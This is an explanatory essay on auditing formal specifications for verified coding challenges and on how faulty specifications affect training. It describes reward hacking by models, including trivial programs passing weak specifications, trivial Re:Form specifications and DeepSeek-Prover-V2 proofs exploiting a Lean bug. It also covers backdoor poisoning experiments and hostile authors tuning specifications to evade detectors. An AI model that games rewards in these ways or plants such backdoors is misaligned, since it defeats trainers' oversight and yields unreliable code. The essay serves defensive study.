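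If either search succeeds, the kernel can check the result, so nobody has to trust the program that found it. A failed search shows little, because the contradiction may just be hard to find. The platform can instead require the author to supply an input and a proof that it meets the precondition. This rules out a vacuous specification but not a nearly vacuous one. For example, the assumption `xs.length < 1` holds only for the empty list. Requiring proofs for several ordinary inputs would expose it.

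The platform can also require the author to solve the challenge before posting it, because an accepted solution proves that the challenge is possible. But this excludes problems the author can't solve, which are the ones a sponsor would most want to pay for.

None of these tests uses the problem description, so they can't show whether a consistent specification is the right one. The original transfer theorem, which lets a program rob Ann, would pass them all.

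### Programs that should fail

A tester can also write a program that is clearly wrong and try to prove that it meets the specification. If the proof succeeds, the specification is weak. But one such program may not reveal every weakness. The program that never charges Ann reveals the weakness in the original transfer theorem but not in the version with the backwards `OnlyTheseChanged` condition.

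A platform can test a specification against some wrong programs automatically, without understanding the challenge. For every new specification, it could have an AI prover try to prove correct the functions that always return 0, false or an empty list, or that return their input unchanged. The empty-list function passes the ascending-only specification, and the always-false function passes CLEVER's palindrome specification. A trivial function is sometimes the right answer, so if a proof succeeds, the platform should ask the author about it rather than automatically reject the specification.

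A specification may be weak even if the proof attempt fails. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three language models a problem description and a C program, and asked them for a specification to check the program against the description. In 903 cases the program was wrong, but the models were not told this. Verification against a faithful specification should fail in all of these cases.

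GPT-5.5 produced 727 well-formed specifications for incorrect programs, and verification failed, as it should, for 694 of them (95%). However, the researchers classified only 235 of those 694 specifications as faithful to the description. Another 156 did not match it, and 303 could not be classified, often because they were too complex for the checking tool. For each of the three models, only about a quarter of the 903 incorrect programs received a specification that the researchers could confirm as faithful. These figures are approximate because the classification relied on running up to 40 test cases and agreed only moderately with human judgement. The researchers also switched off the models' extended reasoning, which probably lowered the scores.

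A tester should not count a failed proof as a rejection. A better approach is to find a specific input on which the wrong program violates the specification, and to prove the violation.

When a specification let a wrong program through, the model had more often copied the program's behaviour than left out a requirement. GPT-5.5 copied the behaviour 27 times and left out a requirement six times. An author who derives the specification from a finished program could make the same mistake, so it is safer to write the specification from the description alone.

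### A second specification

A platform can also test a specification as the CLEVER audit did, by trying to prove it equivalent to a second one written from the same description. If the first has precondition P₁ and postcondition Q₁, and the second has P₂ and Q₂, the prover must show that for every input x and output y:

> P₁(x) if and only if P₂(x); and, if P₁(x), then Q₁(x, y) if and only if Q₂(x, y).

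This compares the specifications one input at a time, which avoids the loophole in CLEVER's equivalence test. It also covers every input, so a rare trigger does not help a bad specification pass. A specification that contains `h₄` differs from an honest one at input 9,998,000,099, so no valid proof can show that the two agree on every input.

A failed proof may mean that the specifications differ or that the prover was too weak, so people had to inspect every such case in the VERINA comparison. An example that one specification accepts and the other rejects is more useful, because a person can decide whether it should be accepted without knowing Lean. In CLEVER's problem 66, for instance, they would decide whether the capital letters in an empty string add up to 0 or to 65.

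The method misses errors that both authors make. If each author gets 10% of specifications wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 1% of challenges, and even then their specifications will often differ. But their errors are unlikely to be independent if they read the same ambiguous sentence, forget the same rule of Lean arithmetic or use the same language model.

VeriEquivBench, a 2025 benchmark, needs no reference specification because it scores whether each specification is equivalent to the program written for it. The program must satisfy the specification, and the specification must allow no other behaviour. This check would catch the palindrome specification, which allows a program to answer false when it should answer true. It would miss a misunderstanding shared by the program and the specification, and it would penalise a faithful specification that allows several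 right answers.

### Language models as reviewers

A language model can compare a specification directly with its description, which purely formal tests cannot do. The measured accuracy of such comparisons varies widely. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, GPT-5.3-Codex reviewed its own specifications and approved 49 (26%) of the 191 that were well formed but wrong.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wanted a reviewer that would miss as little as possible. They took 92 mathematical problems whose errors were already known and asked GPT-5.2 about six types of error in each. It found 91% of the errors (its recall), but only 24% of its warnings were correct (its precision). These figures imply that it raised a warning on more than half of the 552 questions. Checking that many warnings saves a person little work compared with reading everything. They chose problems that already had labels, so precision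 could be quite different on a platform's new challenges.

*SpecGuard*, an online demonstration, looks for deliberately deceptive specifications. It asks Claude Sonnet 4.6 four yes-or-no questions about completeness, independence, logical fidelity and internal consistency, then combines the answers. According to its web page, it caught all 1,024 deceptive specifications in a benchmark and wrongly flagged 6.8% of the honest ones.

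The benchmark seems to contain about as many honest specifications as deceptive ones, but a real platform would have far more honest ones. If one challenge in 100 is deceptive, SpecGuard would flag it and about seven honest ones, so only about one warning in eight would be correct. A hostile author could also run the detector privately and revise the specification until it passes.

### Reports that solvers can prove

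Solvers often study a specification more closely than any reviewer because they have to prove something about it. If they find that a challenge is impossible, they can submit a proof of that too.

For a theorem without a definition hole, a proof of its negation is enough. A coding challenge is different, because showing that one program fails says nothing about the others. The solver has to prove that no function works:

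```lean
theorem impossible : ¬ ∃ f, Spec f := sorry
```

One input is usually enough to prove that no solution can satisfy `Spec`. For example, [2, 2] is enough if `Spec` requires the sorted list to be strictly ascending. The judge can check this proof the same way it checks a solution, so the solver does not need to persuade the author.

Some impossible challenges have no such proof. In Lean, "there exists f" can be true even when no program can compute f. For example, no program can decide whether any given program eventually stops, but the corresponding mathematical function exists, so `impossible` is false for a challenge that asks for such a program. A solver also cannot expect to prove anything when the challenge depends on an open conjecture.

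*Vero*, published in August 2026, accepts proofs of three kinds of fault, including the conflicts between specifications mentioned earlier. Such proofs are possible because its specifications, like `Spec` above, are conditions on an arbitrary implementation.

| What the proof shows | Example |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's own program violates a specification | Combining two bit masks should preserve the length of the first, but the result is shorter when the second is shorter |
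| No program can meet a certain specification | A rule about ordered keys had to hold for any comparison function, even one that gives the same answer for every pair |
| Each specification in a group is possible, but not all of them together | One specification treats "=" as valid padding, while another rejects all characters between "9" and "A", which include "=" |

While building the benchmark, the researchers had AI agents look for such proofs and confirmed 38 faulty specifications in nine of the benchmark's 43 software projects. Agents supplied complete proofs for 34 of these. The researchers reconstructed three more proofs and confirmed the last case by running the code.

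Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 of the 38 and OpenAI's Codex found 30, with 25 in common. If the two had searched independently, the estimated total would be about 40 such faults (33 × 30 / 25), so together they would have missed only one or two. The real number could be higher because both agents probably found the same easy cases.

Corrections need testing as well. Four specifications about bit masks failed because a count could exceed what a 64-bit number can hold. The researchers' first repair was also wrong, and the second agent rejected it. The researchers later proved that the final specifications held for the benchmark's own program.

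Vero's proofs can show that a specification is impossible or that the reference program violates it, but not that a specification is weak. To report a weak specification, a solver can submit an input and a wrong output, with a proof that the specification accepts them. The kernel can check the proof, but a person must decide whether the description forbids that output.

The exception is when the author has declared that every input has exactly one right output. In that case, if the specification accepts two different outputs for the same input, it is provably weak. The platform can look for such pairs by running all accepted solutions on the same inputs. On the ascending-only challenge, merge sort and the empty-list function would disagree on [3, 1, 2]. This check requires at least one solver to have submitted a real sorting function, and it can still miss a rare trigger.

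### When the tests come from the author too

Most of these methods rely on someone who knows the right answer. On an open platform, the same author may write the description, the specification and the examples, and a hostile author will choose examples that the faulty specification passes. For the transfer challenge, the examples could give Ben's new balance and leave out everyone else's. An honest author may do the same by accident, as LeetProof did when its examples missed the same cases as its specifications.

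Writing the tests in Lean doesn't help, because no algorithm can ensure that a formal statement matches what its user wants, as *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024) points out. The tests differ in how much they need from someone other than the author:

| Test | What must come from a trusted source |
|---|---|
| Proof that the assumptions contradict each other | Nothing |
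| Proof that no function meets the specification | Nothing |
| Author's own solution, or an input that meets the precondition | Nothing |
| Two accepted outputs for one input | Nothing if the author declared answers unique; otherwise a judgement on the outputs |
| Trivial programs that should fail | A judgement that the program is wrong |
| Right and wrong examples | The examples |
| Random search for other outputs | The right examples |
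| Equivalence with a second specification | The second specification |
| Review by a language model | An honest description and a reliable model |

The tests that need no trusted source mostly find impossible and vacuous specifications. Weak specifications are more useful to an attacker, and finding them usually requires somebody's judgement. A platform should run the first three tests on every challenge, since nobody can fake a proof that the kernel checks, and save its reviewers' time for the other tests.

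Not every reviewer needs to know Lean. The platform can show someone only the description and ask what should happen in a few cases. Anyone can work out that Ann should have 70 left after sending 30 of her 100, and the platform can turn that answer into a test that the author did not choose. If two people give different answers, the description is ambiguous, and the author can correct it before anyone starts on a proof.

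## What wrong specifications do to models trained on them

Some faulty specifications will get past every test, and on the Arena they become part of a dataset that GasStationManager intends for training coding models. A model can learn from such data in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer adjusts the model to imitate accepted solutions. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions, and the trainer makes it more likely to produce the kind that the judge accepts.

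### Imitating accepted solutions

A solved challenge contains a description, a specification, a program and a proof. The harm from a faulty specification depends on which of these the model is given and which it learns to produce. If the model learns to write a program and proof for a given specification, even a weak specification provides a formally correct example, since a function that always returns [] satisfies a sorting specification that only requires ascending output. If the model learns to write programs from descriptions such as "sort this list", the same function is a wrong answer. If it learns to translate descriptions into specifications, every unfaithful specification is a bad example, including an impossible one that nobody has solved.

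Weak specifications can also supply far more than their share of the solutions, because they are easy to satisfy. Suppose a platform has 100 challenges, two of them weak. If each weak challenge has 50 trivial solutions and each of the other 98 has two real ones, 100 of the 296 solutions are trivial, or about a third. A trainer can avoid this by taking only one or two solutions from each challenge.

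Bad examples may do more damage later, during reinforcement learning. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty rewards. In one of them, six models first imitated worked solutions, 1.2% of which cheated the tests. Two of the six began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Among eight models that skipped the imitation stage, two also learned to cheat, but their real performance only levelled off. These samples are too small to show that the bad examples made cheating more common, but the examples may have made it more harmful.

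### Using the judge as a reward

A common algorithm for reinforcement learning, Group Relative Policy Optimization, has the model attempt each problem several times. Attempt i gets a reward rᵢ of 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then computes the attempt's advantage:

> Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group).

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

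Suppose a model tries the ascending-only challenge eight times. Three attempts return [] with a one-line proof and pass. The other five contain real sorting functions, but only one has a complete proof. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each accepted attempt gets an advantage of 1 and each rejected attempt gets −1. The real sorting functions have an average advantage of (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6. Although the specification accepts real sorting functions, training steers the model away from them because the trivial program is easier to prove correct.

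On an impossible challenge, all eight attempts get 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing. (Real implementations add a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Generating and checking the attempts still uses compute. A vacuous challenge has the same result once the model reliably finds the contradiction, because all eight attempts then pass. Before that, training rewards the model for finding contradictions.

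A specification with the wrong meaning both rewards wrong programs and rejects correct ones. One CLEVER specification defines the median as the point halfway between the smallest and largest values. A model trained on it gets a reward for computing that midpoint and usually none for computing the real median.

What the model learns also depends on whether it can see the specification. If it sees only the description, it may learn that "sort" means returning an empty list. If it also sees the specification, it may learn a more general habit of looking for the simplest program that satisfies the specification. That habit does no harm when the specification is faithful, because every program that satisfies it is correct, so a trainer might not notice the habit until the model gets a weak specification.

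### Random errors and exploitable errors

Suppose a judge accepts a fraction a of wrong solutions and rejects a fraction b of right ones. A right solution then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. The difference is

> J = 1 − a − b.

If the errors are random, theory predicts that a model learns more slowly as J shrinks, stops learning at J = 0 and gets worse below that. Models can often tolerate a lot of random error. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which makes J 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. This prediction isn't reliable for every model, since Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of rewards were reversed.

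A weak specification accepts the same wrong programs every time, so a model can learn to write them. J doesn't distinguish these repeated errors from random ones. On a platform where 9% of specifications are weak, J would be 0.91 even if those specifications accepted every wrong program, which makes them look almost harmless.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested how much this matters. They trained small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task where a computer can easily check the true answer, and then introduced different errors into the reward:

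| Error in the reward | Effect on true performance |
|---|---|
| Random errors at moderate rates | Slower learning, similar final result |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final result |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Levels off too early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Levels off too early |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Falls to almost zero |

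Gupta and Joshi report accuracy of 85.6% with a correct reward, 64.3% with one that mistakenly favoured the word "Certainly" and 0.6% with one that mistakenly favoured "python". The effects differed because models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and then did the arithmetic mostly as before, while models rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like a Python program, followed by an invented output. Egashira and colleagues found that a model could collapse even when the judge had accepted very few wrong answers at the start.

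Unintentionally weak tests have done less damage. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared the original tests for MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, with stricter ones. The original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that the stricter tests rejected, although on inspection only about half of those programs were wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that training on the original tests raised the measured reward by 8.4 points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems. The models did not get better at exploiting the weak tests during training.

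This is probably because "python" earned a reward on every arithmetic problem, whereas exploiting a gap in the tests for one MBPP problem earns a reward only on that problem. Honest mistakes scattered across many challenges should therefore do limited harm, but some gaps recur. For example, an empty list satisfies any requirement of the form "every element of the output is ...", so a model could learn to return [] whenever it sees such a requirement. A hostile author can also deliberately put the same gap in many challenges.

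None of these experiments directly tests specifications with the wrong meaning. The closest are studies of training on mathematical problems with wrong reference answers. In one that Gupta and Joshi describe, the wrong answers were mistakes the model had made. Average accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

### DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Re:Form

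Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a theorem prover trained with reinforcement learning, were invalid but appeared to pass because of a bug in Lean. One was for a miniF2F problem, and two were for PutnamBench, which contains problems from a university mathematics competition. Before version 4.20.0, Lean's `apply?` tactic, which searches the library for a usable theorem, could seem to finish a proof without the kernel checking the theorem. The proof contained a hidden `sorry`, but the bug suppressed the usual warning.

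Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained with reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that increases their reward, but three proofs are not enough to establish that. The proofs show that the model used the bug, but not how often it had earned a reward that way in training. Still, the case is a good reason for trainers to give a reward only when the kernel has checked the theorem, rather than whenever there are no warnings.

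*Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence about specifications. Its models received a finished program in Dafny, a programming language with an automatic verifier, and had to write a specification for it, which is the reverse of what an Arena solver does. At first the researchers rewarded any specification that compiled and that the verifier could prove. The models learned to leave out anything difficult and add trivial statements, such as a postcondition that −1.111 equals −1.111.

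The researchers then added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written. If the reference has precondition P and postcondition Q, and the model's version has P′ and Q′, the verifier must prove for all inputs and outputs:

> P implies P′; and, if P holds, Q′ implies Q.

The model's version must cover every input that the reference covers, and must demand at least as much of the output. For a model with three billion parameters, the results were:

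| Training | Specifications that pass the verifier | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 48.0% | 26.6% |
| Reward for passing the verifier | 85.2% | 30.7% |
| Additional reward for strength | 75.0% | 44.7% |

The first reward raised the pass rate by 37 points but the share of strong specifications by only four. Yan and colleagues also report that this share was falling as training continued.

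The reward for strength only partly solved the problem. Yan and colleagues examined 115 failures by a model trained with it and classified 60 as weak, 51 as unverifiable and four as trivial. Incomplete specifications were still common among the failures, though blatant cheating had become rare. Some of the 60 may not actually be weak, because the category includes cases where the comparison with the reference failed for technical reasons. The method also needs a trusted reference. An open platform that lets models write specifications and rewards them only for what the judge accepts would have the same problem, with no reward for strength to reduce it.

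### Poisoning experiments

Data poisoning means placing chosen examples in training data to change what a model learns. In many experiments, the goal is to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents however large the dataset is, so larger datasets are not safer. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with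 100. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Fine-tuning is closer to how a trainer would use coding challenges, and there too the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

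The behaviours in these experiments were simple. A subtler one, such as leaving out a frame condition only in code that handles payments, might need many more examples. The researchers also did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic safety training. Souly and colleagues cite work by Cotroneo and colleagues, who attacked AI code generators by poisoning their fine-tuning data.

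In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment to poisoning an open platform that has a sound judge. They mixed 200 altered problems into sets of 8,000 mathematics, 13,000 science or 10,000 programming problems and trained models on them by reinforcement learning, without changing the program that gave the rewards. After training on the poisoned programming set, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave harmful responses to 64.3% of test requests that contained the backdoor's trigger, compared with 15.2% after training on clean problems. Its programming score was almost the same, at 40.9% after poisoned training and 41.3% after clean training. Adding more clean problems did not weaken the backdoor much.

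This experiment poisoned the wording of the problems, not their answers, so such a problem on the Arena could have a faithful specification that passes every test. A platform therefore has to check problem descriptions for unrelated text. Guo and colleagues concede that their triggers are long instructions, which makes them easier to detect.

### What nobody has tested

Researchers do not seem to have published any experiment in which they poisoned a collection of formal specifications, or the training data for an autoformalization model, and measured the effect on a model trained on it.

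The closest evidence about autoformalization concerns accidental errors. Gupta and Joshi describe JURY-RL, a method that takes a model's most common answer to a mathematical problem, translates it into Lean and gives a reward if a prover can prove it. About 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong, but models trained this way did about as well as models trained on the correct answers. In one case, the average scores were 35.40 and 35.56, respectively.

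Many developers also share training environments, such as sets of software bugs with tests that a repair must pass. One audit in the survey found wrong repairs that passed the tests for 28.5% of sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified and at least 25% in R2E-Gym, another collection. An attacker could exploit such gaps, but the auditors did not train a model on them, and Gupta and Joshi found no study that had.

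### Why 180 missed errors are not 180 poisoned documents

Suppose a platform supplies 100,000 challenges and 2% of them, or 2,000, have wrong specifications. A screen that catches 91% of these, the recall of the better reviewer in Ammanamanchi and colleagues' test, would find 1,820 and miss 180. It would also flag at least half of the sound challenges, though a trainer with plenty of data could discard everything flagged.

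The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed all taught the same behaviour, so comparing that number with the 180 wrong specifications doesn't show whether the dataset is safe or nearly unsafe. If the 180 are honest mistakes, one may omit a rearrangement clause while another mishandles division by zero, and their effects won't add up to a backdoor.

Poisoned documents and weak specifications also can't be counted as equivalent. Each poisoned document demonstrated the unwanted behaviour, whereas a weak specification in reinforcement learning only permits it, and the model has to discover it. The model may also attempt the same challenge many times. Nobody knows how many weak specifications would have the effect of one poisoned document, or whether there is a fixed ratio at all.

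The 91% recall also doesn't apply to a hostile author who has tried the screen beforehand, because all of that author's challenges might survive, however many there are. The 180 is an estimate of how many honest mistakes remain. To assess the risk of an attack, a trainer needs to know how many of the surviving challenges have the same gap or come from the same people.

### Defences for trainers

A trainer can answer that question only with good provenance records. For each challenge, these should list who posted it, who solved it, which version of the description and specification the trainer used, which judge checked the solutions, and which models were trained on it. When somebody finds a gap, the trainer can look for similar gaps in challenges from the same accounts and identify the affected models.

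Limits on each contributor should be absolute numbers, not percentages. In a set of 100,000 challenges, a 1% limit would let one person supply 1,000, four times the number of documents used in Souly and colleagues' successful attacks. With a limit of 20, an attacker would need ten accounts to place 200 challenges. Such limits only work if creating an account takes some money or effort, and a trainer should also look for the same gap in challenges from different contributors.

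A trainer can quarantine new challenges for a few weeks before adding them to a training set. The delay does little harm and gives solvers time to report impossible specifications. Solvers are less likely to report weak ones, so the trainer should use the time to look for wrong programs that pass. In the MBPP study, only 16 attempts per problem were enough to predict where the tests would reward wrong programs, and repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the wrongly rewarded cases. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) builds new tests from faulty programs and selects a set that catches different kinds of error. A trainer could run similar tests on programs that already have proofs.

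During training, it helps to test the model on a small set of carefully reviewed challenges that it doesn't train on. If the judge accepts more and more solutions while performance on the reviewed set stalls, the model may be exploiting a gap. Occasionally switching to a trustworthy reward only partly solves the problem. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect verifier on every tenth step, models that would have levelled off eventually caught up. Preventing collapse required using it on every second step, and even then the models kept producing the trigger.

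Adjusting the algorithm for the expected error rate does not reliably help either. In the study of wrong reference answers, this adjustment failed even with the true error rate, and only rechecking the answers worked. For a platform, this means correcting or removing the faulty specifications.

Removing a challenge from the dataset doesn't remove its effect from a model that has already trained on it. Further training on clean data gradually weakened one of Souly and colleagues' backdoors, but the speed depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. Guo and colleagues tried four existing defences against their attack, and these reduced its success by only about 10% on average. The more dependable remedy is to go back to a copy of the model saved before it trained on the bad data, and train again without that data. This requires less retraining if the trainer uses challenges from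 open platforms only in the last stage of training, but then no later clean training will weaken a backdoor that nobody has found.

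## What programming contest sites learned about problem authors

Programming contest sites accepted problems from outside authors long before anyone posted verified coding challenges. Both face a similar difficulty, because an author supplies both a description and the material that decides which programs pass, and the two may disagree. Contest sites have developed ways to catch such faults before a contest and to repair the damage afterwards.

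### Preparing a problem on Codeforces

Codeforces is a contest site whose contestants write many of its problems. They prepare the problems in Polygon, a web service that anyone can use. MikeMirzayanov, who created both, began work on Polygon in autumn 2008. Until then, most teams had shared files under semi-formal rules, such as adding "_slow" to the name of a slow program, and newcomers got confused.

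Every Codeforces problem needs a validator, a program that checks whether a test input obeys the limits in the description, such as "n is between 1 and 1000" or "the graph is a tree". It also needs a checker, which determines whether a contestant's output is right. Comparing the output with a stored answer is often enough, but some problems have several right answers, such as different valid routes through a maze. About a quarter of the problems collected in *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) needed a special comparison.

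The author also supplies a model solution, which Polygon runs to produce the expected answers, and some programs that should fail. Each program meant to fail has a label for the expected failure, such as "time limit exceeded" for a deliberately slow one. If the slow program passes, the tests are too easy. Testers write their own solutions, and a coordinator from the site Codeforces checks the work and suggests changes.

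Most of these parts have a counterpart in a formal challenge:

| Contest problem | Formal challenge | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Validator | Precondition | A validator has to run; a precondition only has to be stated |
| Checker | Postcondition | A checker may rely on the model solution's answer |
| Model solution | A solution by the author | The author of a formal challenge may not have one |
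| Deliberately wrong programs | Programs that should fail | A formal test can cover all inputs |
| Deliberately slow programs | Usually none | Few specifications limit running time |
| Testers' programs | Answers from people who read only the description | Testers' programs can answer any number of inputs |
| Coordinator | Reviewer | A reviewer also has to read Lean |

Some conditions are much easier to express in a formal language. In *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote validators and checkers, and people had to step in for fewer than 5% of cases, mostly on hard problems. One obstacle was a problem description that guarantees the graph has a route visiting every point exactly once. A validator has to find such a route, which can take extremely long, whereas a Lean author can write "there exists a route" in one line. But it may be impossible to run the Lean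 condition on an example.

Validators and checkers can contain bugs too. Fefer_Ivan, announcing an update to Polygon, wrote that authors often neglected to test them. Those who did usually tested by hand and didn't save the tests, so a co-author could not repeat them after a correction. Polygon now stores these tests with the problem. Formal challenge authors could also store tests for preconditions and postconditions, and rerun them after every edit.

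The deliberately wrong programs are also useful for checking formal specifications. For *VeriContest*, a language model wrote five plausible but flawed versions of each program, and the researchers kept those that passed some but not all of the ordinary tests. Wrong outputs from these programs and other sources exposed 60 postconditions that were too weak. The researchers could turn only 85% of the postconditions into executable code, so they could not check the rest this way.

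Even with all these checks, Codeforces restricts who can publish. Since January 2021, authors have needed either a contest rating of at least 2100, which only strong contestants reach, or previous experience as an author there. KAN, who announced the rule, attributed it to the site's limited resources for reviewing proposals. A high rating shows that someone can solve hard problems, which is not quite the same skill as writing a correct description.

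### Hacking other people's programs

Contestants also test each other's programs. Under Codeforces's original rules, a program first ran on two to ten preliminary tests, which usually left out the largest inputs and unusual cases. A contestant whose program passed could lock the problem, giving up the chance to resubmit, and then read the programs of about 20 others in the same "room". Submitting an input that made one of those programs fail was called a hack.

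A successful hack earned 100 points and an unsuccessful one cost 50. If p is the chance of success, a hack was worth trying when

> 100p − 50(1 − p) > 0,

which means p > 1/3. The penalty discouraged people from trying inputs at random. If the input broke the rules in the description, the site ignored the attempt. Topcoder, another contest site, already had a separate challenge phase, and one commenter noted that it prevented contestants from copying each other's code, so that they could not automate their challenges.

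Hacks during a contest seem to have become rarer. Um_nik, an experienced contestant, reported that a coordinator had asked for preliminary tests as strong as the final ones. More hacking now happens after the contest. Educational rounds and rounds for less experienced contestants have a 12-hour open hacking phase, in which successful hacks earn no points. The site then reruns all submissions on the enlarged set of tests, as qwexd explains.

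After almost any other contest, members of the top division have a week for "uphacking". The site automatically adds each input that breaks a program to the problem's tests, but the contest results stay the same. MikeMirzayanov forbade hacking programs that contain deliberate mistakes, since people could otherwise write programs just to break them and fill the tests with useless inputs. Uphacking stayed closed to ordinary users for the same reason.

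### Hacking a specification

Codeforces can settle most hacks automatically because it trusts the author's material. The validator confirms that the input is allowed, the model solution produces an answer, and the checker compares the contestant's output with that answer.

When MikeMirzayanov announced uphacking, a reader asked how anyone could hack the author's solution, since the site uses it to produce the expected output. Others replied that the site treats that solution as correct. If it fails, the hack ends in a system error, and a person has to investigate. Uphacking could therefore repair the tests but not the author's solution.

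A hack of a specification would be an input with either a wrong output that the specification accepts or a right output that it rejects. No other part of the challenge has more authority than the specification, so a person would always have to judge the hack from the description. If the description is vague, the author can reply that the specification is exactly what they meant.

The verdict also matters more when someone hacks a specification instead of one contestant's program, because a successful hack casts doubt on every accepted solution.

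One reader of the uphacking announcement suggested a partial answer, looking for inputs on which the authors' and testers' programs disagree. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) gives an example of two programs that passed every test for a benchmark problem but disagreed on a list of seven numbers, for which one printed 159 and the other 167. If the problem has a unique answer, at least one program is wrong, and a person can work out which. Comparing accepted solutions to a verified challenge can reveal a weak specification in the same way.

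### How often contest tests give the wrong verdict

Contest sites rarely publish their full tests, so researchers who want to train models on contest problems generate their own. They can measure the quality of these tests by running programs for which the contest site has already given a verdict. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *AutoCode*, compared five sets of tests on 7,538 problems, using 195,988 programs by human contestants, half of them correct:

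| Tests | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 7.7% | 46.3% |
| CodeContests+ | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| TACO | 11.5% | 26.9% |
| HardTests | 12.1% | 25.8% |
| AutoCode (their own) | 3.7% | 14.1% |

All five sets rejected correct programs more often than they accepted incorrect ones. In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found two main reasons for this in the original CodeContests. Only 67.1% of its 1.18 million generated inputs were valid, and a correct program may crash or print nonsense on an input the description forbids. CodeContests also had no special checkers, so it rejected correct answers that differed from the stored one. Of the 10,166 problems they examined, more than 4,000 rejected at least 90% of correct programs.

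These two faults correspond to a precondition that is too weak and a postcondition that is too strong. A proof covers every input, so it removes errors caused by testing too few. But it doesn't correct a wrong validator or checker, and an author who would make those mistakes in a contest can also make them in Lean.

The reliability of a set of tests also depends on who writes the programs being tested. The HardTests paper measured precision, the share of accepted programs that are actually right. For the hardest problems and programs by a small language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, precision was 18% with the TACO tests and 56% with the HardTests tests. For programs by people, averaged over all difficulties, it was 81% with TACO and 79% with HardTests. One reason for the difference is that models more often write programs that give correct answers but run too slowly, which small tests do not catch.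 Running out of time accounted for 30% of the models' wrong programs and 15% of the people's.

Hacks close many of the remaining gaps. Shi and colleagues built an AI agent that reads a wrong program and designs an input to break it. On 1,000 ordinary problems, adding the agent's inputs raised the share of wrong programs rejected from 85.7% to 96.3%, while the share of correct programs accepted hardly changed. The best model broke 65% of the programs it attacked, but only 24% with extended reasoning switched off. Finding a hack evidently requires some understanding of the program, which random testing doesn't use.

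Adding tests can also do harm by rejecting correct programs. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), new tests cut the average share of wrong programs accepted from 8.27% to 2.11%. But on 134 of the 257 problems that received new tests, some programs previously counted as correct failed. A few of those programs may have been wrong all along, and other failures may have come from faulty tests. The paper suggests using the pattern of failures to distinguish the two. If several different tests reject the same group of programs, those programs probably lack a required property. If a single test rejects many programs that pass every other test, that test is suspect.

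Adding a clause to a postcondition works the same way. It can only reduce the number of wrong programs that pass, but it may also reject correct ones. After strengthening a specification, an author should therefore check it again on outputs known to be correct.

The official tests have gaps as well. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes a benchmark containing 1,046 submissions that passed the standard tests on UOJ, an online judge, before a user's hack exposed a fault in each. These are known failures, so they don't give an error rate for the site.

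### Faulty problems in live contests

The least harmful mistake is a bad test input. After one contest, the University of Waterloo withdrew five inputs that broke the problem's stated rules and retested every submission without them. No verdict changed, because each program that had failed on a bad input also failed in the same way on a good one. Wang and colleagues mention that even the 2007 world finals of the ICPC, the leading university contest, had an incorrect test.

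A wrong description is harder to repair. In September 2025, Codeforces Round 1048 included a problem whose statement omitted the condition that contestants could perform a certain operation only once. Its author explained the mistake in an apology, *I am very sorry for Codeforces Round 1048 D2D/D1B* (maomao90, 2025). The problem began as an easier version with a single query, for which the statement and a slow but simple solution were both correct. While making it harder, maomao90 removed the condition to tidy the statement, believing that the solution would stay the same, but a counterexample with four numbers showed that it did not.

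Several top contestants could not solve the problem, because a program that correctly solved the published version would fail the tests. A commenter on Sul_A.'s blog pointed out that anyone whose program had passed had solved the published problem incorrectly. Codeforces decided not to count the round toward anyone's rating. Correcting the tests could not give strong contestants back the time they had spent on the problem.

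This is the contest equivalent of a wrong specification, and it happened despite a qualified author and a coordinator. The author's edit looked like a simplification. A platform for verified challenges should treat a change to the English description as seriously as a change to the Lean code and rerun its tests after either.

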